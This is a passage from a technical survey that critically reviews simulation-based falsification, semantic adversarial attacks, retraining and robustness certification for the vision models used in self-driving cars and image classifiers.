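| 20 | 34 | 33.3 | −1.3 | −5.3 | unsafe either way |
| 20 | 50 | 33.3 | 14.7 | −5.3 | uncertain |
| 25 | 60 | 52.1 | 5.9 | −24.1 | uncertain |

Below about 18 metres per second, the radar alone gives the car enough room, so no classifier error can break the requirement. For speeds up to 30 metres per second and distances up to 60 metres, the region of uncertainty covers only about 7% of the combinations, so the search for misleading pictures can ignore the rest.

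An error inside the region may still be harmless. In the third row, the car has to start braking at least 35.3 metres from the obstacle. If the classifier misses the obstacle at 50 metres but recognises it at 40, the robustness value is 4.7 and the car brakes in time. If it doesn't recognise the obstacle until 33 metres, the value is −2.3 and the car brakes too late. The last step therefore goes back to the full simulation.

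The method assumes that a classifier does the most harm when it is always wrong. That holds here because braking later is always worse. It could fail for a controller that brakes when the classifier reports a car and accelerates when it doesn't. A classifier that switches back and forth between the two answers might then cause a crash from a speed and distance where a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong would both be safe, and the search would skip that case.

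### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tried the method on an emergency-braking system modelled in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. The car started at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, and the specification required only that the car not hit it. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relied on a camera and an image classifier, which could put the system into a warning mode before it had to brake.

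To find mislabelled scenes, the researchers pasted a car onto a picture of a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested the classifier AlexNet on 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where it failed. On 300 further scenes, the map was wrong about AlexNet's output 8.7% of the time. A similar map for Inception-v3 was wrong 17.3% of the time, so such maps are better for suggesting scenes to test than for ruling scenes out.

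AlexNet tended to miss cars between the two lanes. The table shows the results when the researchers tested six of its errors in the full simulation.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |

Three of the errors caused a crash and three were harmless. To check that the classifier had caused the crashes, the researchers moved the obstacle sideways to a position where AlexNet recognised it. With a starting speed of 27 miles per hour and a starting distance of 45 metres, this raised the robustness value from −23.86 to 9.09. The paper's printed definition of robustness has the opposite sign, but its results follow the usual convention.

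Robustness values are also a limited guide when searching for crashes. At 25 miles per hour, starting 5 metres further back changed the value from −24.60 to 7.67. In a search that began with the safe case, the value of 7.67 would have given little indication that starting 5 metres closer led to a crash.

The simulated controller probably contributed to the crashes too. At 25 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 10 metres, well within the radar's range. A controller that made better use of the radar might have avoided the crash despite AlexNet's mistake.

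Inception-v3 mislabelled a car 4.88 metres away but labelled the neighbouring scenes correctly. The error made no difference to the system, which relies on radar at that distance. Even with a perfect classifier, the approaching car crashed from any speed of 4 miles per hour or more.

In their 2018 paper, Dreossi and colleagues present the Inception-v3 results differently, treating the error on the more distant of two mislabelled cars as harmless but saying the error on the nearby one might break the safe distance. The nearby car may be the same isolated error, since both papers describe a "corner case" found by varying the same three features. If so, the mistake could be dangerous in a car that relies on its camera at short range, but not in the Simulink model. Distance is also not a reliable sign of danger, because AlexNet's harmful errors involved cars at least 40 metres away. In the Udacity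 driving simulator, where braking depended on the camera alone, most of the misclassified images the researchers tried led to a collision.

### When a search finds nothing

A counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail. A search that finds none proves that the system meets its specification only if it covered every case, which sampling can't do. Sampling could easily have missed Inception-v3's isolated error, for example.

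Dreossi and colleagues don't expect to prove such systems correct. They suggest that a proof would need a verifier for the two simplified systems and a systematic way to cover the whole region of uncertainty. Random testing can support a weaker claim. If 300 independent random runs produce no violation, the violation rate is probably below 1%. That estimate applies only to scenes drawn in the same way, not to scenes chosen by an attacker.

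A recent experiment with language models shows how misleading a search that finds no violation can be. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) had a language model choose the inputs for each simulation. The prompt contained the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts, with each attempt's robustness value and when it came closest to a violation.

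One specification required a car's speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the start followed by none gave a peak of 119.6 in that period and a robustness value of 0.42. Full throttle throughout violated the specification, with a robustness value of −0.21. A language model can use the meaning of "throttle" to propose full throttle throughout before running any simulation. When the researchers hid the names and the specification from the small model GPT-5 nano, it needed an average of 25.2 simulations to find a violation and failed in one run out of ten. With that information, it needed an average of 1.4 and always succeeded.

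The larger GPT-5 mini ranked first, or tied for first, on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications when compared with the tools in a 2025 competition. On six specifications, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run. On four others, it never found one, although another tool did every time. One of these four concerned gear changes, where GPT-5 mini found nothing in ten runs of up to 100 simulations, while a tool called FReaK needed fewer than nine simulations on average. Gears take whole-number values, so the robustness value stays flat over large areas and doesn't guide the search. GPT-5 mini was also at a disadvantage because it was limited to 100 simulations, while its competitors could use 1,500.

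These searches adjusted control signals such as throttle and brake, and none involved camera images. The approach might also suit scenes, because a language model can interpret terms like "fog" and "car colour" too. However, each attempt on the car benchmark took GPT-5 mini about 82 seconds, so the approach makes most sense when the simulations themselves are slow to run.

### Scenic, VerifAI and a real test track

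Engineers can describe the scenes they want to search in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a family of scenes, such as a broken-down car somewhere in a lane with another car 5 to 8 metres behind it. Each run of the program draws one random scene that satisfies its constraints. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) combined Scenic with a falsification toolkit. VerifAI picks a scene, sends it to a simulator, scores the simulation and can use the score to choose the next scene. It stores the failures in a table, which engineers can search for common features or use to make new training data.

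In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to get round traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change was supposed to start 15 metres before them. The search could vary the position and angle of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and hit it.

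*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) also used VerifAI on aircraft. VerifAI was not in the 2025 competition, but it was designed for systems with cameras, and the competition's benchmarks test control signals without cameras.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) checked whether failures found with the two tools also happen outside the simulator. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right as a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and went on. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they waited. The researchers then repeated selected cases on the real track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

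Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose which cases to test, but more than a third of the cases it classed as unsafe turned out safe on the track. The samples may be small, since 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15 would give these percentages. Some of the disagreement between simulation and track comes from the car's software, which could behave differently when the researchers repeated the same simulation.

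### Errors that the rest of the car absorbs

Most research on attacks against self-driving cars shows that a model gives the wrong label, but doesn't test how the error affects the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of AI in these cars, found that only 25.4% of the attacks and defences had been tested on the whole system. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%.

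They then ran the missing test for three well-known attacks that put a pattern on a stop sign to hide it from the detector. The simulated car approached the sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, in three weather and three lighting conditions. Judged by the detector alone, the attacks worked very well. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. The other two each hid it for at least 50 frames in a row at 10 miles per hour.

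Yet two of the attacks failed to make the car run the stop sign in any of the 45 combinations, and ShapeShifter succeeded only at 10 miles per hour. The car's object tracker stores recent detections, so it doesn't lose an object when the detector briefly misses it. The detector had usually recognised the sign from further away, and the tracker kept it until the car stopped. At 10 miles per hour, ShapeShifter hid the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it.

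Some errors were also harmless in the braking study, but there it was because the Simulink model had a second sensor. Here the car was protected by its memory of earlier frames, which tests on single images can't measure. To check the simulation, Shen and colleagues compared ShapeShifter's effect on the detector in simulation with its effect in 20 real drives, and found an average correlation of 0.75.

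The result means that a high success rate against a detector is a poor predictor of how often the car will do something dangerous. Hidden stop signs can still be dangerous, though. A pattern that hid the sign from every distance would give the tracker no earlier detections to use, and the survey lists four attacks aimed at trackers themselves.

### Attacking a car's map of the road

A more recent attack targets the part of a self-driving system that maps the road. Models such as MapTR turn the pictures from six cameras into an overhead map of lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings, which a planner uses to choose a path. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a method that searches for shadows, wet patches and other plausible changes to the road surface that make MapTR draw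 the wrong map.

MIRAGE starts from real driving photographs and encodes them for a diffusion model trained on road scenes. It shifts the codes slightly, adds noise and runs the last 6 of the model's 20 denoising steps to produce new pictures. The true road layout guides the generation, which should preserve the road's shape. CLIP can steer the changes towards a description such as "a wet road surface". PGD then adjusts the codes over 30 steps, using gradients from MapTR.

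On 100 scenes from nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, MIRAGE cut the average number of road boundaries that MapTR detected from 8.14 to 3.44, a drop of 57.7%. The researchers gave the resulting maps to a simple path planner and compared MIRAGE with an ordinary pixel attack and with printed patches beside the road. All figures for this comparison are percentages.

| Attack | Boundaries lost | Path leaves the road | False stop or swerve | Path cost rises |
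|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 57.7 | 52 | 33 | 96 |
| Pixel attack (PGD) | 72.0 | 55 | 34 | 95 |
| Roadside patches | 19.2 | 39 | 20 | 95 |

The paper's summary gives 96% as the share of planned trajectories that MIRAGE corrupted, but this figure comes from the last column, which counts any increase in the planner's cost, however small. The patches score 95% despite removing far fewer boundaries, so the measure hardly distinguishes a strong attack from a weak one. The off-road rate, which counts paths that cross a boundary MapTR had detected in the original pictures, is more informative. For comparison, this rate was 24% to 28% on unaltered scenes that the researchers chose because MapTR did especially badly on them.

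MIRAGE could also add false boundaries, about 1.9 per scene, which neither of the other attacks could do. These led to a false stop or swerve in 33% of scenes. Its effects were also harder to remove with standard defences. A median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, restored 80.7% of the boundaries that the pixel attack had hidden but only 35.7% of those that MIRAGE had hidden.

These planner tests still don't test the whole system. The planner draws one path from one map, and no simulated car follows it, so there is no run from which to compute a robustness value. Later frames might correct the map before the car reaches the edge of the road, much as the tracker did with the stop signs. When Wang and colleagues gave the boundary-removal pictures to VAD, a driving model that uses several frames, its planned path moved by an average of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.46 metres under the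 pixel attack.

It is also unclear how often the altered pictures kept their meaning. The attack favours pictures in which MapTR finds fewer boundaries, and painting over a kerb can achieve that. In the researchers' test, two vision-language models judged 80% to 84% of the altered pictures realistic, compared with 97% to 99% of the originals, but a road with a missing kerb could still look realistic. To find out whether the meaning changed, people would need to mark the boundaries in both versions.

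For a physical test, the team ran MIRAGE on pictures of a closed road, copied the main shapes onto the asphalt in chalk and drove over the road again with cameras on the roof. With the removal pattern, MapTR no longer detected the divider in the middle of the road but still detected both road boundaries, which the main experiment had measured. With the other pattern, it reported a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist and a fragment of a false boundary. The test covered one stretch of road, at a different time of day from the original pictures, and didn't include random chalk marks for comparison. It therefore shows that drawings on a road can change MapTR's output, but not how much of the change was due to MIRAGE's particular patterns. The team also didn't connect the chalk-road maps to a planner, so it's unknown whether a car would have driven differently.

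## Retraining a model and certifying the result

Researchers usually repair a model by training it on the images that fooled it. The procedure is much the same for colours, rendered scenes and driving simulations:

1. Attack the current model and collect the images that fool it.
2. Give each image its correct label. After a meaning-preserving disturbance this is the original label, though the box around a moved car has to move with it.
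3. Mix these images with ordinary ones and continue training.
4. Attack the new model afresh, starting from images it did not train on, and check its accuracy on unaltered images.
5. If it still fails too often, repeat the process with the new failures.

Dreossi and colleagues describe the mixing as a change to the loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an altered version $x^*$, training lowers

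$$L(x,y)+\lambda L(x^*,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the altered image counts. The attack would produce a different $x^*$ if the weights changed, but each training step ignores this and treats $x^*$ as a fixed picture.

### Training on colour shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 on the original photographs and, in every pass through the data, added copies with randomly shifted hue and saturation, without searching for shifts that fooled the network. They then ran their attack on the new network, with up to 1,000 fresh trials per image. Accuracy under attack was 69.1%, compared with 5.7% for the original network, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

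Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how many images come from attackers. If a share $p$ of images comes from an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts, the retrained network is more accurate overall when $63.4p>3.7(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ is above 5.5%. Below that, retraining adds more errors on ordinary images than it prevents on attacked ones.

The retrained network still got about three in ten images wrong under attack, even though the attack used only shifts within the training range. The attack searches for the worst shift for each photograph, which random training images rarely include. Hosseini and Poovendran also expect the network to remain vulnerable to other meaning-preserving changes, such as rotation, because training on recoloured pictures gives it no practice with them. Sun and colleagues try to cover several kinds of change at once by searching for less sensitive network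 architectures, which designers can combine with retraining.

### Old examples and fresh ones

Testing a retrained model on the images that fooled the original can miss failures. Those images exploit the original model's weaknesses, and the retrained model has different ones. Suppose a classifier fails on buses seen from 25 degrees and from 40 degrees, but the attack finds only the failure at 40. Retraining may correct that failure and leave the other. The retrained model would then classify all the old images correctly, but a new attack would find the failure at 25 degrees.

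Jain and colleagues ran both tests on rendered objects. They replaced a random half of the training images with semantic counterexamples and retrained each network for 20 more passes through the data. The table shows percentage accuracy when the training and test images came from the same kind of attack.

| Network and attack | Before retraining | Retrained, old examples | Retrained, fresh examples |
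|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, sCW | 48.5 | 95.0 | 87.9 |
| VGG-16, si-FGSM | 52.9 | 93.6 | 79.7 |
| VGG-16, sGD | 65.7 | 94.6 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, sCW | 69.7 | 95.5 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-50, si-FGSM | 46.8 | 94.6 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-50, sGD | 61.2 | 94.7 | 56.9 |

New attacks show that retraining worked for VGG-16 and did little or nothing for ResNet-50, although all six networks look repaired and almost equally good on the old examples.

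Even for VGG-16, testing on old examples overstates the gain. The network retrained on sCW images classified 95.0% of old sCW images correctly, but 87.9% of fresh ones. The fresh tests used 232 images instead of 3,670, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the 87.9% accuracy runs from about 83% to 91%, and the original network scored almost the same on the small set (48.3%) as on the large one.

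Jain and colleagues' conclusion that training against one attack gives some protection against all three holds for VGG-16 but not for ResNet-50. The VGG-16 network retrained on sCW images also scored 88.4% against fresh si-FGSM images and 91.8% against fresh sGD images. After retraining on si-FGSM images, ResNet-50 classified 93.8% of the old sGD images correctly but only 33.1% of the fresh ones, below the 61.2% it had scored before retraining.

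The paper's ResNet-50 table obscures this because its row for the original network repeats the VGG-16 figures exactly. ResNet-50's accuracy under sCW before retraining was 69.7%, according to another part of the paper, but the table lists 48.3%, which makes the 71.1% reported after retraining on sCW images look like a much larger gain. The column for accuracy on unaltered images also matches VGG-16's exactly, so there may be other copying errors, and the ResNet-50 results need repeating before anyone relies on them. If they are right, retraining may have helped so little partly because the ResNet-50 attacks used larger steps, so the network had to learn a much wider range of camera angles from the same number of images.

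Jain and colleagues also did not test the retrained networks with the most damaging search, sampling poses from a wide Halton sequence, which had reduced the original VGG-16 to 27.4%. Nor did they retrain a network on the Halton images, so it is unknown whether gradient attacks produce better training data than sampling, which takes little compute.

### Several rounds of retraining

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, repeated the cycle with the object detector YOLOv3. Their method redraws one or two objects in a photograph, keeping each object's pose but mixing its new appearance from real objects of the same class. It uses gradients to find a mixture that fools the detector. A majority of human checkers accepted the original label for 93% of the edited objects, compared with 99% of real objects.

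The experiment's control was a detector that received the same extra training on real photographs only. After four rounds of attack and retraining, the detector's mean average precision on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, was 47.1, against 46.2 for the control. On UnRel, which shows objects in unusual situations, it was 40.8 against 38.8. Retraining therefore made the detector slightly better on ordinary images, whereas the colour training had made VGG16 worse.

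Keeping the edited objects realistic seems to have mattered. When the attack could change an object's appearance without staying close to real examples, retraining on the resulting images lowered precision to 45.8 on COCO and 37.9 on UnRel. These tests all used real photographs, so they measure general accuracy, not how easily a fifth attack would fool the final detector.

### Information worth

Retraining is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which images are worth adding. Jain and colleagues propose a measure called information worth. It groups a set of images by the label the model gives them and asks how mixed the true labels are within each group:

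$$\hat E=\sum_i \gamma_i E_i,\qquad E_i=-\sum_j p^i_j\log p^i_j.$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the share of images that the model labels $i$, and $p^i_j$ is the share of those that really belong to class $j$. $\hat E$ is thus the uncertainty about the true label that remains once we know the model's answer. A high value means these images confuse the model, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that it could learn from them.

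If a model classifies 100 images of buses and 100 of boats and gets them all right, the information worth is 0. If it gets 90 of each right and mistakes the rest for the other class, the information worth is 0.47 bits, and if it gets half of each right, it is 1 bit. But if it calls every bus a boat and every boat a bus, the information worth is 0 again, even though these images would be very useful for training. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a low information worth does not imply high accuracy.

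Their final version adds the LPIPS weighting described earlier and counts each image partly towards every label, in proportion to the probability the model gives that label.

Information worth did not predict the results of retraining well. For VGG-16, sCW images had the highest worth of the three gradient attacks (0.95) and gave the best retrained network overall. But the network trained on sGD images (0.72) did better than the one trained on si-FGSM images (0.88) against two of the three fresh attacks. For ResNet-50, si-FGSM images had the highest worth of any set (1.03) but produced the weakest of the three retrained networks against every attack. The measure describes how confused the current model is, which does not determine how well the model will perform after learning from the images.

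### A retrained detector in a braking system

A better classifier does not necessarily make the surrounding system safe. Dreossi and colleagues tested this in the Udacity driving simulator, using a small network that detected cows on the road. The car braked whenever the network detected one. They trained the network on 800 of 1,000 road images, and it reached 95% accuracy on the test images. Using falsification, they then found positions, angles and colours of the cow that led to a collision.

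They added the test images the network had misclassified to the training set and trained two new versions with different losses. Both reached about 92% accuracy on the validation images. In the simulator, cars using either version still hit the cow when it was placed in one of the harmful configurations, but at a lower speed, because the network recognised it earlier.

The paper gives no speeds, but a calculation shows how much braking earlier can help. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared hits an obstacle at 12.6 metres per second if it starts braking 20 metres away. If it starts 30 metres away, it hits at 6.3 metres per second, with a quarter of the energy. Both runs violate a requirement to stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle. If the simulation stops at impact, both have a robustness value of −2, because the distance reaches zero in each.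 To score the slower crash higher, an engineer would have to include impact speed in the specification.

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that adding some counterexamples to the training set may not remove them all, and suggest combining retraining with safeguards that operate while the car is driving. The experiment was also small, adding only about ten pictures (five per cent of a 200-image test set) to the 800 already used for training. Once those pictures are in the training set, they can no longer be used to test the model.

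### Hinge loss and guessing

In a related experiment, Dreossi and colleagues tried to make the cow detector avoid confident mistakes in particular. They trained it with a hinge loss,

$$\max\Big(0,\;k+\max_{i\neq y}\hat y_i-\hat y_y\Big),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the network's confidence in label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. With a negative $k$, a wrong answer costs nothing as long as its confidence exceeds that of the right answer by no more than $|k|$. The table gives results for three values of $k$. Log-loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so lower is better.

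| $k$ | Accuracy, counterexamples | Accuracy, original test | Log-loss, counterexamples | Log-loss, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| −0.10 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| −0.25 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Dreossi and colleagues read this as a preliminary sign that the loss improves accuracy on counterexamples but lowers it on the original test. A simpler explanation is that the network learned nothing. There are only two labels, so random guessing would score 50%. A network that gives each label a probability of one half has a log-loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, almost exactly the figure in every row.

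The loss makes this outcome easy to reach. If the network gives the correct label a probability $q$, the loss is $\max(0,\,k+1-2q)$. With $k=-0.1$, the loss is zero whenever $q$ is at least 0.45, so it provides no gradient to change a network that answers "50% cow" to every picture.

A network could also reach the 0.89 accuracy without any skill. The original network got every counterexample wrong by definition, so even guessing would look like an improvement. If most of the counterexamples were cows that the original network had missed, a network that always gave "cow" a slightly higher probability would get most of them right. The log-loss of 0.68 fits this, since it corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.51 for the correct label. The set was probably tiny as well, because the three accuracies match 6, 8 and 7 correct answers out of 9.

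### Proving that a label cannot change

A retrained model may withstand many new attacks and still fail against another. Certification tries to prove that no change within a limited range alters the model's label. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the range of changes the model can withstand, and a certificate puts a lower bound on it. If an attack first succeeds at a hue shift of 90 degrees and a certificate covers shifts up to 60, the true limit is between 60 and 90 degrees.

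Testing many values does not prove that a classifier is robust, even when only one number varies. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier could be right at rotations of 30 and 30.00009 degrees and wrong at some angle between them. Their method, Semantify-NN, uses existing verifiers, which are programs that calculate bounds on a network's output when its input varies within a range. Those verifiers were built for pixel-norm bounds, so Semantify-NN expresses the change to the image as an extra layer at the front of the network. For a hue shift, the input is then the size of the shift instead of thousands of pixel values.

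Hue suits this well because each colour channel changes in straight-line segments as the hue shifts. If one unit of hue is 60 degrees, the red channel of a pure red pixel stays at 1 until the shift reaches 1 unit, then falls steadily to 0 at 2 units. Green rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first unit and stays there. A few neurons that compute $\max(x,0)$, a common type in neural networks, can reproduce such a curve exactly.

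As an example of what the extra layer gains, suppose a classifier keeps its label as long as $R+G-0.5$ is positive, and the hue of this red pixel may shift by anything from 0 to 2 units. Bounding each channel separately shows only that $R$ and $G$ both lie between 0 and 1. These bounds allow both to be 0, which never happens in this range, so the lower bound on the margin is $-0.5$ and the method can't certify the label. A method that tracks the shift $\varepsilon$ can use the bounds $R\ge 1-\varepsilon/2$ and $G\ge\varepsilon/2$. Together they give $R+G\ge 1$, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the label is safe throughout the range.

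In a real network, the straight-line bounds become loose over a wide range, so Mohapatra and colleagues split the range into short intervals and certify each one. The table gives their average results for hue, in degrees, for networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs or German traffic signs.

| Network | Separate pixel limits | Hue layer | Hue layer and splitting | Smallest shift found by attack |
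|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.7 | 21 | 58 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.8 | 24 | 108 | 118 |
| Traffic signs | 5.5 | 46 | 139 | 143 |
| Traffic signs, retrained on shifted hues | 5.5 | 47 | 144 | 148 |

For traffic signs, the certified hue range ended within a few degrees of a successful attack, so it could hardly have been wider. Saturation, measured from 0 to 1, gave a similar result, with a certified change of 0.435 and a successful attack at 0.444. Retraining widened the certified ranges only slightly, to 144 degrees for hue and 0.458 for saturation.

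These are averages over 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen wrong label, so a guarantee against every wrong label could cover less. The networks were small, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only 60–70% of ordinary images correctly.

Rotation is much harder to certify because each original pixel affects a given point in the rotated picture over only a small range of angles, so straight lines approximate the effect poorly even over 2 degrees. Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that simple splitting would need about 40,000 intervals. They reduced the computation by sharing most of it among neighbouring intervals. For a convolutional network on MNIST, they certified rotations of up to 43 degrees on average, while the attack needed 48 degrees to succeed. The gap was wider for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where they certified 11 degrees and the attack needed 31.

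A verifier of this kind is also limited in how much it can certify in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if it certifies a set of images together, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel average of them. The average of an upright 1 and a 1 on its side is a cross. A good classifier should not call that a 1, so no single pass can certify it for both rotations.

As with the certified digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the proof doesn't show that the label should stay the same. On German roads, a round sign with a red border usually forbids something, while a blue disc gives an instruction. A 120-degree hue shift in one direction turns the red border blue, and people might then read the sign differently.

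### Certifying changes described in words

Semantify-NN needs a formula for the change to the image, and nobody has a formula for changes such as making a dumpling more triangular. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text prompts instead. Its method works with CLIP, which turns pictures and descriptions into embeddings of length 1 and picks the description whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

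To certify a photograph of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, against changes of shape, the method takes two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a plane. The method splits the photograph's embedding into a part within that plane and a remainder, then rotates the first part towards the second prompt by changing its angle $\varphi$. The remainder stays fixed. For any two labels, the difference between their scores is then

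$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ come from the embeddings. The answer can change only at an angle where $m$ is zero for some pair of labels. Solving these equations gives the exact intervals over which the label stays the same. On a scale from 0 for the original photograph to 1 for the target prompt, CLIP kept the label "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then switched to "samosa".

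With invented numbers, suppose that $\varphi$ runs from 0.1 to 0.5 radians and the lead of "gyoza" over "samosa" is

$$m(\varphi)=0.02\cos\varphi-0.06\sin\varphi+0.005.$$

It starts at 0.019 and reaches zero at 0.40 radians, three quarters of the way along. If no other label overtakes "gyoza" before that point, the certified interval runs from 0 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof is about embeddings. Applying it to pictures requires assuming that CLIP's similarity scores measure how triangular a dumpling looks, that the prompts differ only in shape, and that reshaping a real dumpling would leave the rest of the embedding unchanged. If photographs of triangular food also tend to show a different sauce, moving along the path may change the sauce as well. The certificate also covers only one path, and real triangular gyoza may have embeddings that are not on it.

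Yang and colleagues allow for some mismatch between text and images by letting the embeddings of a picture and a prompt with the same meaning be up to $\delta$ apart. The label is then certified only where its lead exceeds $\delta$ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. In the invented example, if that distance is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.01, the lead has to exceed 0.005. The certified interval shrinks to 0–0.55, and the label could switch to "samosa" anywhere between 0.55 and 0.95.

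A realistic budget could be far larger. Matching pictures and captions in CLIP typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.3, so their embeddings are about 1.18 apart. The lead cannot exceed the distance between the two labels' embeddings, so no prediction can be certified with a budget of 1 or more. Yang and colleagues tried a range of budgets but did not estimate the right one, which they say would need further annotation.

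They compared the predicted intervals with sequences of real photographs ordered by the same attribute. For car colour, the share of the range over which the label stayed the same differed between the two by 11.3 percentage points on average, against 32.8 for an earlier method that blends two images. For aircraft viewpoint, the difference was 26.8 points. They also used CLIP to help order the photographs, so the comparison is not fully independent.

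It is also unclear whether the switch to "samosa" is a mistake. When the researchers looked for the real photographs closest to the fully "triangular" embedding, they found samosas. People might well call such a picture a samosa too, in which case the interval ends where the food itself has changed. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.
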